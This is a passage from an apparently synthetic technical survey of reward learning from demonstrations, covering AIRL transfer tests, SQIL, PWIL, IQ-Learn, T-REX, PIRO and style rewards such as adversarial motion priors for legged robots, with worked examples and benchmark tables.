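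The next two tests changed the environment after the reward had been learned. In the first, a wall in a maze forced the learner to go round on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant learned to run, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, they trained a new policy on each learned reward and scored it on the true reward. The figures are average scores over five runs, and higher scores are better.

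| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-path discriminator, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Whole-path discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, reused without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

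In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the learner to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. This was the only learned reward that got the ant moving forwards, but the ant scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward.

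The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is the most informative because it isolates the effect of restricting g. The comparison with GAIL is less fair because GAIL's old policy was tested in the new environment without further training, while AIRL's learners could train there. Fu and colleagues did not test a new policy trained on GAIL's discriminator.

Two implementation details probably helped. In the maze and ant tests, g was a linear function of its inputs, so it had little capacity to fit quirks of the training environment. The discriminator also trained on samples from both the latest round and the previous 20. Without the older samples, a discriminator can lose the ability to score the clumsy behaviour of an early policy, and a new learner in a new environment starts out behaving that way.

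Restricting the reward to the state can hurt imitation when the environment does not change. On Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, a drop from 101% to 67% on a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert scores 100%. The loss was smaller on the unmodified ant task, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3, and slight on a swimming task, from 139.1 to 136.4. Fu and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the usual reward for these tasks subtracts a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. A state-only reward cannot represent anything the expert cares about that the state does not show.

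### Which algorithm trains the policy

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the cause is the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. Some of those studies had used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns efficiently from stored data and adds its own entropy bonus. According to a theorem in the paper, the reward recovered with SAC contains an extra term based on the average log-probability of the expert's next action. The expert's action probabilities depend on the original environment, so this term can mislead a learner in a different one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from fresh runs, but its standard objective has no entropy bonus and does not produce the extra term.

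Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend learning the reward with PPO, then using SAC to train a policy on it in the new environment. They tested five transfers: three between mazes with different walls, one from the ordinary ant to an ant with disabled legs, and one from the ordinary ant to an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, this combination came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Rewards saved at six points late in training all worked, so the good results did not depend on stopping at one particular point.

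These tests support the 2017 finding that AIRL's rewards can transfer, but the explanation is less certain. The theorem assumes an expert with no entropy bonus, but AIRL's derivation assumes an expert with one, and AIRL's reward f − log π already includes that bonus. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) recommends the same combination for a different reason. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that learning from old data makes the updates too variable to recover an accurate reward. Their calculation relies on weights that correct for the difference between old and new policies, but SAC does not normally use these weights.

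PPO and SAC differ in both entropy and data reuse, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. An algorithm that reuses data without an entropy bonus would help separate the two. *Rethinking* tried one such algorithm, TD3, but TD3's gradients vanished during imitation, so the experiment could not settle the question.

### Which environments allow transfer

The two 2024 papers also replace decomposability with a condition on a matrix P, which contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy. The condition is

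rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. It means that if we assign a number to every state, and each number equals the average over the states that come next, then all the numbers must be the same.

*Rethinking* gives a three-state example that meets one condition but not the other. The middle state leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3, and the other two states always lead back to themselves. All three states are linked through the middle one, so the environment is decomposable. But P − I has rank 1, and the rank condition requires rank 2.

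*On Reward Transferability* then examines how often the rank condition holds when P is unknown. It treats P as a random matrix in which no pattern of transitions is favoured in advance. As the number of states grows, P − I almost certainly has exactly one singular value of zero, and all the others are close to 1. A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result, which still holds with a limited number of obstacles. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou conclude that AIRL's framework does not cause failed transfers.

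That conclusion is too strong. Let b be the difference between the recovered and the true reward in each state, and Φ the potentials that produce it. The proof starts from (γP − I)Φ = b, but then solves (γP − I)Φ = 0. Setting b to zero assumes that the recovered reward is correct, which is what the proof was meant to show. The chessboard is a counterexample. If the expert can eventually get from any square to any other, the rank condition holds, but adding 0.9 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 1 on black ones still gives a reward that fits the expert's behaviour. The random matrices also differ from most real environments, because they allow a move from almost any state to any other in a single step. In a maze, each move reaches only a neighbouring position.

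### Tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent results for AIRL are mixed. *Does Latent Context Help?* (August 2026) tested learned rewards on Arctic shipping routes. It froze the rewards, trained new agents on them with PPO, and measured how often the agents reached destinations held back from training. Agents trained on a nonlinear AIRL reward succeeded in 59.1% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for random actions. GAIL's frozen discriminator did about as well, at 61.7%, although its results varied much more between runs. This comparison, missing from the 2017 experiments, suggests that a GAIL discriminator can be a usable reward when training stops before D reaches 0.5 everywhere.

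The standard form of AIRL, with a state-only g, transferred best in the same study, scoring 0.809. The paper concludes that the form of the reward and the stability of training matter more than giving the model extra information about context. A reward can transfer well and still describe the expert's routes badly. Complete routes planned with the nonlinear AIRL reward were 12 to 14 times the correct length.

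AIRL did far worse on a maze whose layout was flipped after training. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, an entry on a benchmark-score site, lists normalised scores from May 2026 of 6 for AIRL, 29 for NEAR and 96 for the newer TRIRL. The entry does not specify whether AIRL's reward was state-only, and Fu's state-action version had also failed when the wall moved. For an ant with two disabled legs, Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)* lists January 2025 scores of 2,098 for the variant AIRL-ME, 2,918 for TraIRL and 3,369 for the expert.

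A change of goal is harder to handle than a change of dynamics. A state-only reward solves the door problem because the goal stays valuable when the route to it changes, but if the goal itself changes, the old reward leads the learner to the wrong place. In *ConTraIRL* (2026), TraIRL reached 96–98% of the expert's return on four simulated bodies when only the dynamics changed, but 50–57% when the goals changed as well. *ConTraIRL*'s method, which represents the dynamics and the goal separately, reached 93–97% when both changed.

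Another approach is to watch the expert in more than one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses which mazes to record the expert in. With 20 recordings, it matched the results of 100 recordings taken from each maze in turn.

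## Deriving rewards from demonstrations without an adversary

A discriminator changes throughout training, so the reward it gives the policy changes too. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, found that a simulated car trained with GAIL's reward would learn to avoid an obstacle, then start hitting it again after the discriminator's next update. Adversarial methods are also hard to tune. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, searched exhaustively for settings that would make DAC work on Humanoid and still got poor results. Both groups turned to rewards that need no discriminator.

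### A reward of 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner

*SQIL* (soft Q imitation learning; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses the simplest of these rewards. It puts the demonstrations into the learner's store of past experience, with a reward of 1 for every step. It adds the learner's own steps with a reward of 0, and draws half of each training batch from each source.

The policy learns through a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return, including an entropy bonus, from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Because Q is learned from stored steps, the learner can benefit from the rewards of 1 before it has reached any of the expert's states. High values spread backwards from the demonstrated states to the actions that lead there, so they favour going back to those states when the learner has drifted away.

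The labels never change, but the reward they amount to does. When the same state-action pair appears in both halves of the data, Q-learning fits the average of its labels, which is

ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_learner)

where ρ_learner now covers all the learner's stored runs. This is the ideal discriminator's D, which approaches 0.5 everywhere as the stored runs come to match the expert. So SQIL removes the discriminator network, but its effective reward still depends on the learner. Reddy and colleagues noticed that the reward for expert-like behaviour decays, and recommend stopping once the training error levels off. Drawing equal halves keeps the reward from decaying all the way to zero.

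Reddy and colleagues also showed that SQIL is close to behavioural cloning with a penalty on the size of the rewards that the policy's values imply. Without the penalty, those values can be arbitrary in states outside the demonstrations. The penalty ties each state's value to the values of the states that follow it. The gradient of the penalised loss is proportional to SQIL's, apart from one term for the value of the starting state.

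In the SQIL paper's tests, SQIL outperformed behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL. But labelling data by its source does not solve the problem of irrelevant features, and the same labels failed in Żołna's test with extra blocks.

### Rewarding familiar behaviour

Random expert distillation, the method of Wang and colleagues, fixes the reward before the policy starts to learn. One network has random weights that never change, and it turns each state-action pair into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the expert's pairs alone. It predicts well for pairs that resemble the expert's and badly for others. If L is the squared prediction error, the reward is

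r = e^(−σL)

The designer chooses σ so that most expert pairs have a reward close to 1. With σ = 10, an error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.90, and an error of 0.5 gives 0.007.

This reward depends only on whether the expert might do something, not how often. If the expert's actions are random enough to cover every possibility, the reward is the same everywhere with unlimited data. Wang and colleagues reply that behavioural cloning would work with that much data.

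A learner that starts far from the expert has a different problem because the reward is near zero in every direction. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the method had to start from a cloned policy, while GAIL could start from scratch. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports the same weakness. To encourage early exploration, it estimates the learner's distribution as well as the expert's, which makes the reward depend on the learner again. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that random expert distillation also performs worse when expert data is sparse.

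With four demonstrations per task, Wang and colleagues' method scored about the same as GAIL on Hopper (3,626 against 3,614), lower on HalfCheetah (3,072 against 4,516) and higher on Ant (3,553 against 3,187). Its results were much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 21 on Walker2d compared with 2,848 for GAIL. But the Hopper and Walker2d scores are weak evidence of imitation, because the method's reward, which lies between 0 and 1, favours survival just as GAIL's does.

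On a driving task with one human demonstration, a car trained with the new method covered an average distance of 4,825 out of 7,485 before a collision, compared with 795 for GAIL and 1,033 for behavioural cloning. On this task, the new method also penalised ending an episode far from the expert's data, which GAIL did not, so the fixed reward may not explain the whole improvement.

### Paying by the distance to the expert

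Dadashi and colleagues' method, PWIL, rewards the learner for being near the expert's recorded state-action pairs, and lets it use each pair only once. They explain the method by comparing the learner's steps to piles of earth and the expert's steps to holes. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move all the earth into the holes.

Finding the best plan requires the whole episode, but the learner needs a reward at every step. PWIL therefore matches each new step to the nearest expert step that is still unused. The total cost of this greedy plan can never be less than that of the best one. When the learner's episode and the demonstration have the same number of steps, the reward in one of their experiments reduces to

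r = 5 × e^(−distance)

Suppose the expert's recorded positions on a line are 0, 2 and 5. One learner visits 0, 3 and 2, and another stays at 0.

| Step | First learner's position | Expert position used | Reward | Second learner's position | Expert position used | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.84 | 0 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 0.03 |

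The totals are 7.09 and 5.71, while a learner that copied the expert exactly would earn 15. The first learner's distances add up to 4. The best plan would match its 3 with the expert's 5 and its 2 with the expert's 2, for a total distance of 2, but PWIL must choose the match at step 2 before the learner's next move is known.

Without the rule that each expert position counts once, the second learner would also earn 15, for standing still. Dadashi and colleagues tested a version without the rule, and performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. However, the rule makes the reward depend on the history of the episode, so it does not assign a lasting value to each state. For example, the first learner earned 0.25 at position 2 but would have earned 5 if it had gone there one step earlier.

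PWIL's main weakness is that it depends on the choice of distance. It divides each measurement by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, so that quantities with large numerical values don't dominate the distance. Without this scaling, performance fell significantly on every task except Hopper. Images have no obvious distance, so for a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, Dadashi and colleagues learned one from 25 videos of human demonstrations. The hand then opened the door consistently. Episodes ended when the door opened, so a bias towards long episodes cannot explain this success.

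PWIL's final performance was better than DAC's on four of six control tasks, equal on Walker2d and worse on Reacher. With a single demonstration, PWIL scored over 7,000 on Humanoid, which indicates running, whereas an agent can score 5,000 by standing still. DAC needed fewer interactions with the environment on three of the tasks.

### Reading the reward off a value function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the separate reward and policy with a single function Q. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a)), summed over actions, and the policy is

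π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The reward comes from subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action:

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

What remains is the part of the return that the learner earned on that step.

Training looks for the Q that maximises

average over expert steps of (r − r²/2) − (1 − γ) × average V(starting state)

The first part raises the implied reward on the expert's steps, with a penalty on large values. The second keeps down the return available to any policy, so that the expert's behaviour scores well by comparison. Each Q determines its own best policy, so there is no separate reinforcement learning problem to solve. Garg and colleagues proved that the objective is concave in Q, so it has a single peak. This holds when Q is a table of values, but the objective may not be concave in the weights of a neural network. With continuous actions, the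 sum inside V is too hard to compute, so IQ-Learn has to train a second network as the policy.

Garg and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards on Hopper, but warned that the learned reward depends on the environment's dynamics. The two-door example shows how this can cause failure. Before the swap, the right door leads to the goal, which is worth 2, and γ = 0.9. Suppose training finds the correct values, with Q = 1.8 for right and 0 for left. Both doors then have a reward of 0, and the only reward is the 2 at the goal. After the swap, the formula gives 1.8 − 0.9 × 0 = 1.8 for going right to the dead end, and 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.8 for going left to the goal. Including the discounted 2 at the goal, going left returns 0 and going right returns 1.8, so a learner trained on this reward would choose the dead end.

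This happens because the values of the intermediate states cancel along a run, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the return is the starting state's value plus the sum of the discounted log-probabilities that the old policy gives to each action. Like the advantage in AIRL, the formula therefore rewards the learner for doing what the old policy would have done. Storing each action's reward before the swap would avoid the problem here, but only because these rewards contain no shaping.

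IQ-Learn's penalty has another weakness: it covers only the expert's steps, so the reward has no lower limit. The best reward for a state-action pair is 1 − ρ_learner / ρ_expert, which is −99 if the learner visits the pair 100 times as often as the expert. LS-IQ, a successor, removes this weakness with a penalty that also covers the learner's steps, like the one Zhou and colleagues use. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) extends IQ-Learn to teams of agents.

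### Learning from ranked demonstrations

To avoid copying the expert's mistakes, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learned a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a network to give each state a reward. If the rewards along two runs add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the second run is better is

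e^(R₂) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the predicted rewards total 3 for the worse clip and 5 for the better one, the correct ranking has a probability of 0.88. Training raises this probability across thousands of pairs of short clips. A reward of zero everywhere fits any single expert's behaviour, but it fails here because it gives a probability of 0.5 for every pair. The reward is then frozen, and a policy learns from it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

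Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained agents and hiding the score from the reward network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. It scored 221 on Breakout, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, and 587 on Enduro, compared with 84. The T-REX scores are the best averages from three training runs.

T-REX assumes that the differences between good and bad demonstrations will still indicate better play beyond the range of the demonstrations. This assumption failed on Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, although the policy still slightly outscored the demonstrations. The choice of clips may have contributed to these problems. In most games, the clip from the better run never started earlier than the clip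 from the worse one, so the network could do well partly by recognising later stages of a game.

T-REX also requires a source of rankings. The main experiments used the true game scores, which someone without a task reward would not have. When online workers compared videos instead, their majority choices were right for 63–88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On simulated robots, ranking an agent's runs by when they occurred in its training, which assumes that the agent was improving, usually worked about as well as ranking them by score.

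*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduces D-REX, which generates its own ranking. It clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions, and ranks the runs with less noise higher. In tests with mediocre demonstrations, the clone performed about as well as the demonstrator when there was little noise and got worse as the noise increased.

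D-REX therefore assumes that the expert does better than chance and that adding noise makes its behaviour worse. It cannot identify a consistent fault. If a driver always brakes too late, noise disrupts the late braking along with the good steering, so the ranking favours both. T-REX could detect the fault if some of its higher-ranked demonstrations braked earlier.

### Limiting each change to the reward

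*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) still changes the reward during training. Its method, trust region reward optimisation (TRRO), limits the size of each reward update, much as trust region policy optimisation limits each policy update in GAIL.

The aim is to make the expert's actions as likely as possible under the best policy for the learned reward. Call this log-likelihood ℓ. It equals the expert's return under the reward minus the best achievable return plus entropy. The difficulty is that every change to the reward also changes the best policy. TRRO starts from the best policy for the current reward and holds it fixed while considering a new one. This gives an approximation, ℓ_old, which has the same value and slope as ℓ at the current reward. Chen and colleagues proved that

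ℓ(new reward) ≥ ℓ_old(new reward) − C × ε

where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair, and C is a constant that depends on γ, the number of actions and the largest possible reward. At the current reward, the right-hand side equals ℓ. Choosing the new reward that maximises the right-hand side therefore cannot lower ℓ. Chen and colleagues call this the first formal guarantee of stability for inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes a finite number of actions and an exactly optimal policy at every round. It does not promise that the method finds the expert's true reward.

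The likelihood is guaranteed never to fall, but only because the reward never changes. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about 1.1 billion. Changing rewards by up to 0.001 can then raise ℓ_old by at most 0.2, but it incurs a penalty of about 1.1 million. The penalty exceeds the gain for any other values too, because ℓ_old can rise by at most 2/(1 − γ) per unit of change and C is always larger than that. The best step is therefore to leave the reward as it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and that the search can get stuck at the current reward, but they don't acknowledge that it always gets stuck.

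The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable weight. It raises the weight when the reward has changed by much more than a chosen target and lowers it when the reward has changed by much less. PIRO also measures the change only on sampled data and improves the policy for a few rounds instead of solving for the best one. The theorem does not cover these shortcuts, so the evidence for PIRO comes from its experiments. In one of them, a lander trained on a frozen PIRO reward mostly coped with wind that was absent when PIRO learned the reward.

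### How the results compare with adversarial methods

PIRO's tests are the most recent broad comparison of the two approaches. Each method learned from a single demonstration of each task below, and the scores are averages over five runs. The adversarial column gives the best of six methods, including HyPE, which trains on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's. ML-IRL maximises the same likelihood as PIRO but gradually shrinks its step size instead of adjusting it as PIRO does.

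| Task | Expert | Best adversarial method | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 (GAIL) | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,158 (GAIL) | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 9,645 (DAC) | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Ant | 5,926 | 2,801 (HyPE) | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 718 (HyPE) | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 3.4 (AIRL) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 |

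PIRO beat every adversarial method on all of these tasks except Hopper. On the five walking and running tasks, ML-IRL was close behind it, so most of the advantage there probably comes from what the two methods share. PIRO's controlled steps may have made a real difference in the maze. IQ-Learn beat the best adversarial method only on Ant and Humanoid.

The adversarial scores may understate what those methods can do. DAC reached 9,645 on HalfCheetah but −3 on Walker2d, which looks more like a failed set-up than a limit of the method. Chen and colleagues mostly kept each baseline's original settings, and Orsini's study found that adversarial results depend strongly on settings. Each PIRO iteration took 96–178 seconds, compared with 3–14 for GAIL, although Chen and colleagues argue that faster convergence makes up for this.

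IQ-Learn's results have varied widely between studies, which is a reason for caution about any method's first results. In 2021, Garg and colleagues reported that it reached 98% of the expert's score on Humanoid and over 99% on HalfCheetah with one demonstration, far ahead of GAIL and DAC. In Chen's tests, which used different experts and training budgets, it reached 34% and 31%. Chirra and colleagues also describe the results of IQ-Learn and similar methods as mixed, citing 2024 comparisons in which adversarial methods often did as well or better. They add that non-adversarial methods are harder to adapt to recordings without actions. That criticism applies less to PIRO, which can learn a state-only reward directly, and to T-REX, which never uses the demonstrator's actions.

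## Combining an imitation reward with a task reward

The methods described so far learn from demonstrations alone. But a designer can often also write a simple task reward, such as 1 when a robot puts a block in a box and 0 otherwise. A reward this rare gives the learner little guidance. If success takes ten correct moves in a row and the learner picks at random among four moves each time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and all the failures earn the same 0. Demonstrations help by showing the learner which moves to try.

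Imitation alone has a different limit, because the learner aims to copy the expert's faults as well. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent experts who are slowed by the interface they use to control the robot. In a test with a real robot arm, ordinary imitation produced a policy that took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object. A method designed to look for faster solutions cut this to 12 seconds.

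### Weighing the two rewards

The usual way to combine the rewards is a weighted sum:

r = w × r_task + (1 − w) × r_imitation

Suppose an expert reaches a goal in six steps, but a shortcut would take three. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The imitation reward is fixed at 0 for each of the expert's moves and −1 for any other move.

| Route | Task return | Imitation return |
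|---|---|---|
| Expert's route, 6 steps | 5.90 | 0 |
| Shortcut, 3 steps | 8.10 | −2.71 |

The shortcut has the higher combined return when 8.10w − 2.71(1 − w) is greater than 5.90w, which means w must exceed 0.55. With a smaller w, the best policy is to stay on the expert's slow route, so more training doesn't help.

This threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. If the penalty for each departure from the expert's route were 2 instead of 1, w would have to exceed 0.71. A weight that works for one task may therefore fail for another. A discriminator's rewards also change in size during training, so a constant w does not keep the balance between the imitation and task rewards constant.

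Retraining the discriminator also makes the switch between routes gradual. Suppose the expert takes the shortcut in 10% of runs, and the learner gets an imitation reward of ℓ once per run for its choice of route. The more often the learner takes the shortcut, the lower ℓ becomes for that route. The learner settles where both routes have the same combined return, which gives

learner's odds of taking the shortcut = expert's odds × e^(2.20w / (1 − w))

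| w | Shortcut taken, frozen reward | Shortcut taken, retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 95% |

If the expert never takes the shortcut, an ideal discriminator gives it an ℓ of minus infinity, so the learner won't take it for any w below 1.

### Fading out the imitation reward

A schedule can start with a small w, while the learner needs guidance, and raise it to 1 as training goes on. With the frozen reward above, the expert's route is best until w passes 0.55, after which the shortcut is best. Once w reaches 1, the demonstrations no longer affect which policy is optimal. But if the learner tries only the expert's route by then, it may never discover the shortcut. If w rises too early, the learner loses its guidance before it has found the goal.

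Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, replace the timetable with a rule that the learner should imitate as well as it can while keeping its task return above a fraction α of the best achieved so far. The algorithm gives the task reward more weight when the return falls below this limit, and imitation more weight when it is above. In the example, α = 0.9 requires an average task return of at least 7.29, so the learner must take the shortcut in at least 63% of runs. With α = 0.7, it could copy the expert completely.

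Their training begins with the task reward alone, to estimate how well the learner can do, and adds imitation afterwards, which is the reverse of a fading schedule. This order suits their tasks, such as walking at a commanded speed, because the task reward gives feedback at every step. With a rare reward, the first stage could fail for the same reason that learners need demonstrations.

### Turning demonstrations into a potential

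Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, use demonstrations to guide exploration, without rewarding the learner for copying them in the long run. They turn the demonstrations into a potential Φ and add the corresponding shaping term to the task reward. By the shaping theorem, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

In the example, suppose every state on the expert's route before the goal, including the start, has a potential of 5, and all other states have a potential of 0. The return then falls from 5.90 to 0.90 on the expert's route and from 8.10 to 3.10 on the shortcut. The shortcut is still better by 2.20, and the difference would be the same with a potential of 500.

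Adding a discriminator's score directly to the task reward can change which policy is optimal, because the scores accumulate over an episode, whereas the potentials in potential-based shaping cancel between steps. A model of the demonstrations can instead serve as the potential. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) does this for robots with continuous states and actions.

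Brys and colleagues' potential depends on the action as well as the state. Φ(s, a) is high if the expert took action a in a state similar to s. The measure of similarity is

e^(−distance² / 2σ)

where each state variable runs from 0 to 1 and σ sets how far a demonstration's influence reaches. With σ = 0.2, the value they used for balancing a pole on a cart, the similarity is 0.98 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.08 at a distance of 1. Φ is the similarity to the closest demonstrated state in which the expert took that action.

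Including the action complicates the guarantee because the term left over after the potentials cancel, −Φ(s, a), depends on the learner's first action. The learner therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its value estimates before comparing actions. Another option is to use Φ only as the learner's initial estimate of each action's value, which affects what it tries first without changing the reward.

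Brys and colleagues used that option in a version of Super Mario Bros. Each learner received one recorded game from one of four kinds of demonstrator: a poorly trained agent that averaged 962 points, a simple hand-written program (1,250), a person (1,924) or a nearly optimal agent (2,619). Even a learner given the poorly trained agent's game improved much faster than one without demonstrations, and its final policy was as good as those from the other methods they tested. A classifier trained to copy the actions did worst with the human recordings, which were the least consistent.

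In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020), a potential based on video of a human runner doubled a simulated runner's speed after 12 hours of training. A potential based on a weak simulated runner did little harm. *D-Shape* (2022) needs only one demonstration, without actions, and uses the distance to a demonstrated state as the potential. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), Suay, Brys and colleagues found that potentials from inverse reinforcement learning can cope better with bad demonstrations than similarity-based potentials.

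The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, and a misleading potential can steer the learner the wrong way for a long time. Shaping also can't teach a style of movement. If a smooth walk and a jerky one earn the same task return, they remain equally good after shaping. A designer who wants the smooth walk has to add a reward that changes which behaviour is optimal.

### From stored demonstrations to a reward for style

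Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the expert's steps permanently in the learner's memory, along with the task rewards the expert earned. It adds no imitation reward, whereas SQIL gives each expert step a reward of 1. Before the learner starts to practise, DQfD trains it on the demonstrations with an extra loss that pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above the values of other actions by a margin. DQfD outscored the best demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games.

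In 2018, Kang, Jie and Feng introduced policy optimisation from demonstrations (POfD), which adds a GAIL-style discriminator reward to the task reward. The discriminator can guide the learner even when the task reward is 0 almost everywhere. The same year, Zhu and colleagues applied this idea to simulated robot arms controlled from camera images. They used a weighted sum of the two rewards and gave the discriminator the positions of the objects instead of the images. The combination did significantly better than either reward alone on tasks such as stacking blocks.

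In these methods, the demonstrations show how to do the task, but in adversarial motion priors (AMP; Peng et al., 2021) they only show how to move. A robot might get the task reward for walking to a target, while the discriminator compares its movements with recordings of a person or animal walking. Since the discriminator receives only successive body positions and velocities, the recordings don't have to include actions or show the task.

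As Wen and colleagues write it, the AMP reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (d − 1)²)

where d is a score that training pushes towards 1 for the recordings and −1 for the learner. For an ideal discriminator d equals 2D − 1, so the reward is 1 − (1 − D)². It is 0 when D is 0, 0.75 when D is 0.5, and 1 when D is 1. A learner that moves exactly like the recordings therefore gets 0.75 at every step, and the task reward alone determines where it goes. This reward is never negative, so it also encourages the robot to stay upright, as GAIL's does.

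### Results on legged and humanoid robots

Recordings made in one setting can conflict with a task in another. Wen and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk on stairs and stepping stones, using motions recorded on flat ground. With a fixed weight of 0.5 on the imitation reward, the humanoid imitated the recordings well but failed on both terrains. With their adaptive rule, it did about as well on the task as one trained without imitation, and it moved more like the recordings than any other version that could do the task.

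They also tested the rule on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, trotting back and forth at 2 metres per second. Its feet stayed in the air for 0.37 seconds per step, compared with 0.28 for a policy trained on the task reward alone. Mechanical work fell by 14.5%, from 1,337 to 1,143 joules, but this saving is uncertain because the reported spreads (±515 and ±450) are more than twice the difference.

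Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) also see the weighted sum as the problem, and in *Task-Centric Policy Optimization from Misaligned Motion Priors* they give the task priority over imitation. Other researchers keep the sum but change which recordings the learner is rewarded for imitating. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) trains one discriminator on getting up after a fall and another on walking and running, and the robot's state determines which one supplies the imitation reward. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) uses the learner's more successful behaviour to learn which recorded motions suit the current situation. This improved performance and reduced the practice needed on five humanoid tasks.

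What the discriminator measures also matters. A walk can look natural while the forces on the feet are wrong, which makes the robot easier to knock over. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced body positions in the discriminator's input with quantities such as momentum and contact forces, taken from motions that a planning program had calculated. Compared with a humanoid trained with AMP, its humanoid withstood 16.7% stronger pushes at an 80% success rate, recovered in 47.9% less time and followed speed commands with 35.4% less error.

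Designers who use a style reward still have to write a good deal of the reward by hand. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) adds a third weighted term to limit impacts, because AMP mainly copies the visible pattern of a movement. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) trains a humanoid that wears a costume. It adds terms for smooth motion and for protecting the costume's shells, and reports that every group of terms was essential.

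Some newer methods replace the discriminator. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* that a discriminator can give uninformative rewards when the learner's movements are far from the recordings. Their method learns a reward from paths that connect the two. *FMP* (2026), a separate method with a similar name, trains a generative model on the recordings in advance. Designers can then inspect the motion the model steers the robot towards, or apply the reward to only part of the body.

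Other methods avoid adding the two rewards together. In *Motion Priors Reimagined*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first train a four-legged robot to imitate animals on flat ground, then train a second policy that builds on these skills to reach goals on harder terrain. *APC-RL* combines several behaviours learned from demonstrations and estimates how well each suits the task before relying on it.

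### Teaching smaller vision-language models

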